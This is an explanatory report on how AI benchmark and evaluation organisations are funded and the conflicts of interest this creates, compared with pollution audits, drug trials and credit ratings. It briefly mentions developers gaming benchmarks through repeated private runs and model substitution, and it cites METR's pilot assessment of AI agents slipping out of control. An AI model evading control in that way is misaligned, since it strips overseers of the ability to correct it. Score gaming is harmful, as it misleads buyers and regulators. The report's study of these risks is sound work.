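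8VC, one of Vals AI's investors, writes in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* that both developers and the companies that buy their models use Vals's evaluations. It stresses that Vals has no model of its own to sell. This removes one conflict of interest, but Vals still earns money from companies whose models it scores. According to Sacra, Vals's free published results bring press coverage, which makes customers trust its paid private evaluations enough to buy them. A serious public error could therefore hurt sales, which gives Vals a good reason to be accurate.

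Most of Vals AI's own benchmarks have three parts, according to its *Methodology*. These are a public sample, a larger private validation set that companies can license for their own testing, and a separate private test set, the only one Vals uses for published results.

The licensed set is valuable because scores on it predict the published score, and Vals provides statistical evidence of this correlation. That also makes the set useful for practice. A developer with a licence can test many versions of its model on it before Vals runs the real test, and can also train on the questions unless the licence forbids it. Competitors without a licence have only the public sample. Nobody has shown that licensees score higher as a result, but Vals could make this easier to study by naming licensees beside the scores.

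Vals's private test sets are a stronger safeguard. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vals limits the number of runs on them, which makes it harder for a developer to keep trying until it gets a lucky score. The paper doesn't give the limit.

The investors also credit Vals with retiring saturated benchmarks, such as a finance test it replaced in May 2026 with one on spreadsheet modelling. The commercial incentive helps users in this case, because customers won't pay much for a test that every leading model passes. The investors also compare Vals with the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. That precedent is awkward because borrowers pay those agencies to rate their own debt.

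Outsiders can read the public samples and rerun the public benchmarks that Vals also reports. According to Vals AI's *About Vals*, they can also use much of its testing software, but they can't check the private answer keys. Vals also publishes error bars, which reflect differences between tasks when it runs a benchmark once. For three benchmarks that it runs several times, they reflect only differences between runs.

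Suppose a model scores 59%, 60% and 61% in three runs of the same 100 tasks. The variation between runs gives a standard error of 0.6 points, while Vals AI's single-run method would give 4.9 points for a score of 60%. The smaller figure estimates how much the score might change if Vals repeated the same tasks. A law firm choosing a model wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, and 0.6 points is much too small an estimate of that uncertainty.

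### Artificial Analysis and its partly private index

Artificial Analysis sells companies a subscription to reports on choosing and running models, according to *Artificial Analysis*, a set of notes on an interview with its founders. It also does private benchmarking for AI companies, according to Summify's summary of an interview about the company. Like Vals, it is therefore paid both by AI companies and by companies that use their models, while its public rankings are free.

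EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reports that private tests and tests with held-out answers came to make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October 2026. The share had been 40% before an update earlier that autumn, according to an announcement that The Code archived. That update added office workflows that Artificial Analysis developed with Zapier, which sells software for automating such work.

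Some tests in the 60% are less secret than others because their questions are public and only the answers are held out. The other 40% of the index is fully exposed to training. If a developer raised its model's average on that part alone by five points, the index would rise by two points, which is twice the gap between Claude Fable 5.1's scores at its two highest effort settings.

Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each test, so readers can recalculate the index with different weights. They can also rerun the public tests, but they have to trust the company for most of the score. A model that ranks higher on the public tests than on the private ones may have been trained towards the public ones, although the difference could also arise because the two groups test different skills.

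To guard against the kind of substitution that happened with Llama 4, Artificial Analysis runs its tests through accounts that developers can't trace to it. This makes it hard for a developer to give the tester a better model than other customers get. It doesn't prevent training towards the test, but few other safeguards cost so little.

The company has a conflict of interest because it sells private tests to the companies in its index, though the available evidence doesn't show that this has changed a score. Customers who use the index to decide what to buy give it a reason to keep the scores accurate. It would help to know how much of the company's revenue comes from each group, because an evaluator that earns 5% of its revenue from developers can lose one as a customer more easily than an evaluator that earns 80% from them.

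### Data suppliers that publish benchmarks

A benchmark can work as an advertisement for training data. A data supplier publishes a test on which the leading models do badly, and developers who want to improve can buy similar tasks from the supplier, which already has experts to write them. The supplier can benefit without charging for the benchmark or altering scores, as long as it chooses a weakness that it can help fix.

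The market for AI training data is large enough to make funding benchmarks worthwhile for suppliers. The Next Web reports that Mercor, which supplies experts for AI training, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, about ten times Arena's figure. If a supplier of that size spent $1 million on a benchmark and earned a 20% profit on extra sales, it would break even if the benchmark raised its sales by 0.5%. Data suppliers may pay for tests that no charity or university could afford, and they already know how to find and check experts. Micro1, whose economists argue that expert judgment is scarce, sells the same kind of labour as Mercor.

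Humanity's Last Exam shows both the benefit of this kind of funding and the conflict of interest. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety paid for a public test that researchers and rival companies could use for free. Its low launch scores also drew attention to difficult expert questions, which Scale could supply. But the main known distortion in those scores is that the models used to filter the questions were at a disadvantage. That doesn't depend on Scale's business, since a university using the same filter would have had the same problem.

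In June 2025, five months after the exam's release, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Meta develops models that compete in Scale's rankings, so Scale now has a shareholder that benefits directly if its later decisions favour those models. Such decisions include which models to test, which questions to correct and when to report results on the holdout set. The purchase can't explain the original choice of questions or the launch scores.

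Any evaluator can check for some kinds of favouritism by rerunning Meta's models on the exam's 2,500 public questions and comparing the results with Scale's. If Scale's scores were consistently higher than the reruns for Meta but not for other developers, that would be evidence of bias. Outsiders can't run this check on a benchmark whose questions are all private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats both Scale AI and Chatbot Arena as private evaluators because each hides a different part of its process. Scale chooses the questions on its private tests, while Arena's visitors write their own.

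Snorkel AI, another data supplier, funds other people's benchmarks through its Open Benchmarks Grants. If the finished tests are open, rivals can inspect the questions, so Snorkel has little chance to influence the scores in secret. It has more influence when it chooses which proposals to support. A company that sells training data for coding agents, for example, would have a commercial reason to prefer coding benchmarks even if medical ones were more urgent. Applicants should also ask whether the support is money or the sponsor's own services, since a benchmark built with a supplier's experts advertises those experts. These are reasons to read the terms carefully, but they don't show that the grants have distorted anything.

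A supplier's benchmark becomes more influential when an independent company adopts it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis added GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over 4,592 pages of documents, to its index. The test comes from Surge, which supplies human labelling to developers. Developers can raise their index scores by improving their models at this task, and Surge may be well placed to sell them the data to do so. Artificial Analysis could have good technical reasons for choosing the test, but readers should know about Surge's commercial interest.

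The businesses of ranking models and supplying data are also starting to overlap. The Next Web quotes Arena's chief executive as saying that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI. When Arena announced its January funding, it listed fresh, expert-level data among the things its customers wanted. So a developer can pay Arena for help improving a model that Arena then ranks publicly.

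### What to ask of any commercial ranking

The most useful number a ranking company could publish is how many private variants each developer tested before the one on the list. Readers could then roughly correct for selection themselves. If a developer tested ten variants and the standard error was 8 points, up to about 12 points of the winner's lead might be luck. The company wouldn't have to reveal the variants' names or scores, so developers could keep their unreleased products secret.

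The tested model may not be the one that customers get, so readers have reason to check. A written promise from the developer is some evidence that the two are the same, but a test through an ordinary customer account is stronger evidence. If the model's weights are downloadable, the evaluator can run the public files.

Besides listing its paying customers, the evaluator should say what share of its revenue comes from the developers it ranks, how much comes from the largest of them, and whether any shareholder also owns a stake in a ranked developer. It should also name everyone who has bought practice questions, training data or early results. A developer that has bought a report on its own failures has had help that its rivals haven't, even if they all take the same test.

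A buyer judging the test itself can ask for separate results on the public and private parts, the number of runs allowed on the private part, and the method used to calculate the error bars. An outside auditor should be able to read the private questions and answers under a confidentiality agreement. If the evaluator or its partners also sell training data, the auditor should check why they chose the test's subjects and whether the sales team knew about the questions before release.

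Some companies won't answer all of this, but their rankings can still be useful. A buyer can use one to draw up a shortlist, treat small gaps as ties and test the remaining models on its own work. The buyer should be much more careful about using a ranking as proof that a model is safe, because a few points gained through selection or a biased choice of tasks could decide whether the model passes.

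## Grants from philanthropies and governments

Philanthropies and governments can fund evaluators that have nothing to sell, unlike Arena and Vals AI, which need customers to stay in business. Epoch AI, METR and ARC Prize all depend on such funding, though each has a different policy on what it will accept from developers.

### Where Epoch AI's money comes from

Epoch AI publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. Nine of them, worth about $47.8 million in total, came from Coefficient Giving. The largest was $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donors with stated amounts gave $2.2 million in total, so Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the listed money. Its share was about 93% before October.

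The 96% is Coefficient Giving's share of the gifts listed with amounts, not of Epoch AI's whole income. The list omits smaller gifts and gives no amount for a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Epoch AI also earns money from clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the investment firm Bridgewater, but doesn't publish what they pay. If clients had paid a hypothetical $10 million in total, Coefficient Giving's share of gifts and client payments combined would be about 80%.

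Donors set aside very little of the money specifically for benchmarks:

| Purpose the donor named | Amount | Share of listed donations |
|---|---|---|
| General support | $46.2 million | 92.3% |
| Public tracker of data centres | $2.7 million | 5.5% |
| Computing | $0.6 million | 1.2% |
| Benchmarks | $0.27 million | 0.5% |
| Robotics and biology research | $0.27 million | 0.5% |

Epoch AI probably spends a good deal of its general support on benchmarks, but it also studies chips, energy use and the cost of training, so not all of the $47.8 million is benchmark funding. General support lets Epoch AI pay for dull work, such as checking old answers, without a donor's approval.

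### A benchmark made of unsolved problems

Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's launch post, *FrontierMath*, describes 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key to leak or give to a funder.

Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a symmetry known as M23. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial qualifies, but no known search method could find one.

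Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can check case by case. For these, the model must submit an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

This method excludes most of mathematics, including work that builds new theories. A verifier can confirm that an object exists but not that none exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, can't be solved in the required form. In a set of 50, that is at least 5 and probably fewer than 20, so a model could stop making progress because it had solved all the solvable ones.

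Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it and doesn't report percentage scores. Testing a model is still expensive. At the July 2026 launch of the larger set, each model got four attempts per problem and up to a million output tokens per attempt, so testing one model on 50 problems could take up to 200 million tokens.

The benchmark also needs ongoing repair. Epoch AI removed five faulty problems from *FrontierMath* between March and September 2026, according to the change log on the benchmark's page. Two had verifiers that might have missed correct solutions, two weren't important enough, and one asked for a counterexample that might have been too large to check.

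Deciding who solved a problem also takes judgment. In August, Epoch AI credited the M23 problem to humans, partly because one of the solvers said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. The next day it provisionally credited AI with another problem, based on a statement from an Anthropic researcher who named three people and Claude as the team. In September it added a "human + AI" label and reclassified several problems. Even with a charitable grant, the evaluator still relies on what developers report about themselves, and Anthropic benefits when its model gets the credit.

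OpenAI paid separately for access to the verifiers. This let it check large numbers of attempts automatically, although it couldn't buy answers. Anyone without access has to email a solution to Epoch AI and wait. The automatic feedback could help a system search for a solution. Buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and they share publication rights with them. If buyers also had to report the number of failed attempts, readers could see how much effort a success took.

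Epoch AI charges for the verifiers because its main cost is paying mathematicians and every solved problem shrinks the set. OpenAI is still the only buyer, so some of the money for expanding a philanthropically funded benchmark comes from a developer that wants to do well on it.

### What METR and ARC Prize accept from developers

METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

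This last rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that the organisation was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees often own shares in their company, so nearly half of METR's funding could have come from people who might lose money from a bad result.

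METR does accept free use of models, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. This access is worth a lot. Testing one model on METR's January 2026 suite took 1,368 runs, with six attempts at each of 228 tasks. At $48 per run, the average for an attempt on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, that would cost about $66,000. The true cost could be much lower because many of METR's tasks are short.

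METR could use donations to replace that gift for models already on sale, but not to get early access to an unreleased model if the developer refused. Even an evaluator that accepts no payment therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses. For example, METR's *Why donate?* page mentions that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside frontier companies might slip out of control.

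Unlike METR, the evaluator Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules stop clients from paying more for a flattering result, but a client that dislikes a result can still hire a different evaluator next time. METR's policy avoids that problem but depends on generous donors.

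ARC Prize accepts donations from developers. It began as a competition run by what it calls a small, self-funded team, and became a non-profit foundation in 2025. The amounts stated in an undated sponsor list on its *Contribute to Open AI Progress* page total $713,500. Google gave $100,000, or 14% of that total, and no other stated donation was above $50,000. The investor a16z, which also backs Arena and Vals AI, gave an undisclosed sum.

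ARC Prize announced five AI labs as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. Their money was to pay for more and better games, the software to run them, and outreach to researchers. All five agreed to ARC Prize's standard testing policy, and the foundation promised that donations wouldn't affect how it verified scores. It also recruited four professors to audit the testing.

Those safeguards cover the scoring, but donors may get a say in the benchmark's design. ARC Prize tells potential donors that some of them may join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for its next benchmark, and that significant contributors may be invited to join its board. A developer in one of these roles could start preparing for the next test before its rivals knew the criteria. ARC Prize could bar developers from these roles, or at least name everyone who holds one.

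ARC Prize was close to developers before they donated to it. In December 2024, while the team was still funding itself, it tested o3 with OpenAI, and ARC Prize's president appeared in the company's launch broadcast. Publicity can tempt an evaluator as much as money can, since a new benchmark needs well-known models to attract attention.

### What grant programmes produce

Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals, which began when it was called Open Philanthropy, are the most important philanthropic programme for benchmarks of dangerous abilities. Government testers have used some of these benchmarks, which is better evidence of their value than a count of papers but doesn't show how long they stayed useful. For every grant, a funder could publish how long the benchmark stayed useful and what it cost, at almost no expense.

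The UK's AI Security Institute also gives grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project. It covers security research in general, such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. A grant of that size could pay for a set of short questions, but not for a benchmark that needs $1 million of human baselines.

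According to AI Engineer, the 2026 ARC Prize competition offers $2 million to people who make progress on its puzzles and share their methods. That is nearly three times the stated donations on the ARC Prize Foundation's sponsor list. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that entrants submitted 90 papers in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI published ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation.

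This is an impressive return for a small organisation, but prizes may shorten a benchmark's useful life because they pay people to solve it. A funder whose goal is measurement should keep prize money separate from the budget for building and repairing the test.

Few donors pay specifically for maintenance. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes an exception, a $70,000 grant for a tournament to measure human performance on some of the problems and for testing to make sure the benchmark captured everything models could do. The description doesn't mention checking the answer key. At the $600 a problem used in the earlier estimate, the grant would have paid to review 116 of the 350 problems.

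Many of the errors remained until the 2026 audit, and lack of money doesn't fully explain the delay. Epoch AI received $8.5 million in general support a month after the $70,000 grant and could have spent 2.5% of it on reviewing every problem. Unrestricted funding can pay for maintenance, but only if the recipient chooses to prioritize it over new projects.

### What governments spend on evaluation

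The UK spends far more than the US on its main AI testing body:

| Body | Current budget | Planned or proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year until 2029/30 | An extra £120 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About $10 million in fiscal 2026 | $28 million in the budget request for fiscal 2027 |
| EU AI Office | No comparable published total for evaluations | Hires outside evaluators for technical help |

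The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), set the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million, equal to half the £240 million budgeted for those four years, but didn't specify how many years it would cover. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the extra funding at $161 million. At that exchange rate, even the original £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times the American figure.

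Congress provided CAISI with up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 33 people and no computing. A budget presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, lists a baseline of $11 million and a planned increase to $28 million.

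A House committee has backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. This only sets what Congress may provide, and Congress would have to vote the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. Any funder faces the same problem because the cost of running new models changes quickly.

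The EU AI Office buys expertise from some of the evaluators that donors also support. METR advises it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income. Epoch AI lists technical consultations for the office in 2026. Neither organization says how much the office pays.

All these budgets pay for much more than benchmarks. The UK institute also studies how to reduce risks, advises officials and gives grants, so its £60 million does not mean Britain could build 80 benchmarks a year at $1 million each.

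### What a government can do that a donor can't

A government can make testing a condition of selling a model. It can give testers classified information that a charity couldn't obtain, such as the methods of hostile hackers. It can also fund the same measurement every year, long after it is no longer new enough to interest a foundation.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability show why repeated measurement is useful. The institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Officials need that trend to estimate how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, and a single test couldn't have revealed it.

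Government money is slow. GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) covered the American budget request in April, for a fiscal year that began in October. Even if Congress had approved the request on time, CAISI would have waited six months for its increase. SWE-bench Pro lost most of its range in not much longer. A government can avoid some of the delay by giving its testing body a reserve to spend without a new budget or tender.

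Secrecy is another drawback. The US government hasn't published the criteria in its framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release, so the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see them. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government handed over 132 pages with nearly all of the substance blacked out. Marcus strongly criticises the administration's AI policy, but readers can check the pages for themselves.

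Some of that secrecy may be justified, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon could help someone build one. But a government can keep the questions secret and still publish what it tests, what score counts as a failure and who decides. Otherwise a developer that fails has no way to check whether the test was sound, and the public can't tell whether a developer passed because its model was safe or because it had political connections.

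Political change affects both CAISI's funding and its mission. CAISI was the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In its 2027 budget request, NIST says that CAISI's larger budget should serve America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, although good benchmarks need the measurement science that those laboratories are known for.

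A government body that aims to help American companies may still measure accurately. Its results are most believable when they go against that aim, such as a finding that a Chinese model is better than expected. Outsiders should be more careful with results that favor American companies, and other governments can help check them by running the same tests.

Public bodies can also become dependent on developers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The government is investing half that amount, £100 million. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so the credits don't directly affect any ranking. But if it were asked to judge whether those companies' models were dangerous, it would have METR's problem with free access on a much larger scale.

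### Whether grant money is neutral

Grants avoid a conflict of interest over scores that comes with developers' money, since a foundation gains nothing if Claude beats GPT. But grant funders can still influence what evaluators study and whether they can keep operating, so grants leave evaluators less independent than people often assume.

Epoch AI would have trouble replacing Coefficient Giving. The listed gifts from all other donors since 2022 add up to about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 alone. Even without pressure from the funder, staff may avoid work they expect it to dislike. Epoch AI says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. General support also helps because the donor doesn't choose individual projects, and a large grant paid in advance protects the evaluator until the next renewal. The evaluator is most exposed in the months before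 that renewal, so a funder that wants independent work should make its renewal decision early.

Having many donors protects an organization less if the same donors fund the whole field. Schmidt Sciences, for example, has supported Epoch AI, METR and ARC Prize, so all three would lose a supporter if it stopped funding AI evaluation.

Donors' views on AI risk clearly influence the choice of subjects. Good Ventures files even its grant for a mathematics benchmark under potential risks from advanced AI. METR exists to find evidence about catastrophic risks, and many of its supporters presumably share that concern. Critics may suspect that such an evaluator will exaggerate what AI can do, though at least one of METR's results points the other way. METR reports that in a randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. One study can't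 rule out bias, but METR could have left this one unpublished if it wanted only alarming results.

Funders' influence on the choice of subjects is harder to counter. Adding funders with other interests would reduce it more than asking the existing ones to be neutral.

Staff and investments create further ties. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work mattered most. This makes sense as a hedge, but Epoch AI's own findings could affect the prices of shares it owns. It says the holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, and one benchmark would probably have only a tiny effect on them. Epoch AI could settle most of the doubt by publishing the holdings or leaving them to a manager who doesn't see results early.

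ARC Prize board members François Chollet and Mike Knoop also work at Ndea, an AI company. The test they oversee reflects Chollet's view of intelligence, so Ndea could do well on it simply because its founders share that view. ARC Prize's outside auditors can check that the scoring is fair, but they can't remove that advantage.

People also move between funders and evaluators. Ajeya Cotra helped launch the first benchmark grants at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and now works at METR, which doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its donors. Moves like this are hard to avoid in a small field, and Cotra's knowledge is useful to both sides. They create a conflict of interest when someone assesses a grant to a recent colleague. A funder can prevent this by assigning the decision to someone else.

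A funder can do the most about the maintenance gap. It can include money to repair and retire the benchmark in the original grant, and pay the last part after the launch. If the benchmark needs few repairs, the evaluator can use the remaining money to start on the next one.

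## Pooled funds that separate the payer from the evaluator

Developers and foundations can both stop paying an evaluator whose work they dislike. A pooled fund is meant to prevent this by letting an independent body choose and pay the evaluator. The best evidence that this arrangement can make reports more honest comes from pollution audits in India.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The regulator certified auditors, could decertify those who filed false reports, and didn't let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

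*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

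The old system worked badly despite its safeguards. Plants in the comparison group paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

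The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change. The exact size of the reduction is less certain, because it was 19 points when the researchers corrected for differences in which plants filed reports.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations but often did for extreme ones, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to clean up. Accurate benchmark scores will probably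 change developers' behaviour in the same way, where a customer or regulator acts on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so their experiment doesn't show how well central payment would work alone. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would get more work even at a fixed fee. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

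The central pool also differed from the funds proposed for AI because the researchers raised the money for the study themselves and the law already required the audits. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how auditors behave when their clients can't choose or pay them, but no evidence about whether companies would contribute voluntarily or whether the largest contributors would gain influence over the pool.

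### Sponsored drug trials and paid credit ratings

A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark to check its results, much as a second laboratory can check a pollution reading, but the rerun can't show whether the payer chose a subject that suited its interests. Medical research suggests that this kind of influence matters even when a study follows the usual rules.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed with their results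 less often than those of other studies.

Sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that an industry bias exists which those checks don't detect. Companies may choose weak comparison treatments or questions they expect to favor their products. They may also sponsor trials mainly of products that already look promising, in which case some of the difference would be legitimate. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

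Adding other funders may help a little. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The comparison is observational, and trials with favourable results may be cited more often. Even so, the 80% figure gives little support to the idea that one independent co-funder makes a study neutral.

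Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison because two agencies rated the same bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards. They rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise occurred only where issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

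A later study, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), disputes that the rise was bias. It found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, perhaps because issuers gave them more private information. Both explanations could be partly right, and both studies concern the 1970s. The second explanation matters for a pooled benchmark fund because developers that no longer hire the evaluator may be less willing to give it early access to a model or help it fix a broken test setup. The fund should therefore require contributors to provide access as well as money.

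Charging the users of ratings can also create bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which raters paid by investors tended to favour their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Changing the payer can just change who benefits from the bias, so an evaluator paid from a pool still needs checks.

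### A fund paid for by a levy on AI investment

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund that would hire outside assessors for AI companies' models. It would work as follows:

1. Each leading developer pays in a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, with 0.05% as the example. Philanthropies can add to the fund.
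2. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
3. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor and which testing methods are acceptable.
4. The fund, and not the developer, selects and pays the assessor.
5. Assessors move to a different company after a set period, and they have a protected way to report interference.

Koivula and Tlaie's range of $10 million to $50 million per company is arithmetically correct, after rounding. A company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. Five companies in that range would therefore contribute between $47.5 million and $250 million in total. But the $19 billion and $100 billion figures are total capital spending, while the levy covers only the part that goes to general-purpose AI. If that part were half of the total, the contributions would be halved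 too.

At the same rate, a company would owe $500,000 for every $1 billion it spent on general-purpose AI in 2026, or $100 million if it spent $200 billion. The fund would grow automatically as companies built more data centres, which is useful because the cost of testing leading models is also rising.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computers has little capital spending, however powerful its models are, while the cloud company that owns the machines would pay the levy on them. Companies could also argue about which buildings and chips count as spending on general-purpose AI. A levy based on what developers spend on computing, owned or rented, would spread the cost more fairly, but somebody would have to verify the figures.

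### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms. The firms would have to meet minimum standards to be accredited. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would decide which auditor examined which company.

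The last recommendation comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, because a company couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. Accreditation is less reassuring, because Gujarat already certified its auditors under the old system and they still misreported. A clearinghouse would also need to repeat some of the tests, which isn't one of the memo's four recommendations.

The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the testing under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse, which would accredit and assign the auditors, could come under the same influence. An administration that wanted a company to pass could get friendly auditors accredited or change how auditors are assigned. Assigning them at random by a published procedure would make the assignments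 harder to manipulate.

### From auditing models to building benchmarks

Both proposals are for audits of models. An auditor examines one company's system or practices, often against an existing standard. A benchmark has to be designed first, applies to many companies' models and loses its value if the questions leak. A benchmark fund therefore has to settle some matters that an audit fund can mostly ignore.

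The choice of topics matters most because a payer has the most influence there. Contributors could suggest topics in public, but a panel of people who use the results should choose them. The panel might include hospital buyers, security officials and researchers with no financial ties to developers. It should publish its reasons and the proposals it rejected, so that outsiders can see whether it keeps avoiding subjects on which the contributors' models do badly.

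Random assignment works better for running tests than for designing them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and all of them could take the same measurements. A fund that wants a benchmark of research mathematics may find only two or three capable builders, so it should choose among them on merit. It can then randomly assign a qualified evaluator to run the finished benchmark on each company's models, and have another evaluator repeat part of the work.

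Having a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the attempts wouldn't cost much. One run of 15 models on the 77 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost about $56,000, so repeating 231 attempts would add about $11,000. This check would catch only fairly large errors, because agents' results vary from run to run. If the result changes by chance on a fifth of tasks, the two evaluators' pass rates across all 231 repeats would have to differ by about six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A developer with three models in the test would have only about 46 repeats, so the difference would have to reach 13 points. A fund that suspects favouritism towards one company should repeat all of that company's runs.

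The fund should own the benchmark's items. When a single developer pays, the evaluator is a safer owner than the developer, as the FrontierMath contract showed. But an evaluator that owns a benchmark built with pooled money could later sell access to it, or could shut down and leave the items unavailable. If the fund owns the items, it can move the benchmark to a new evaluator. Its charter should say that the items go to another non-profit if the fund shuts down, so that contributors can't get them by closing the fund.

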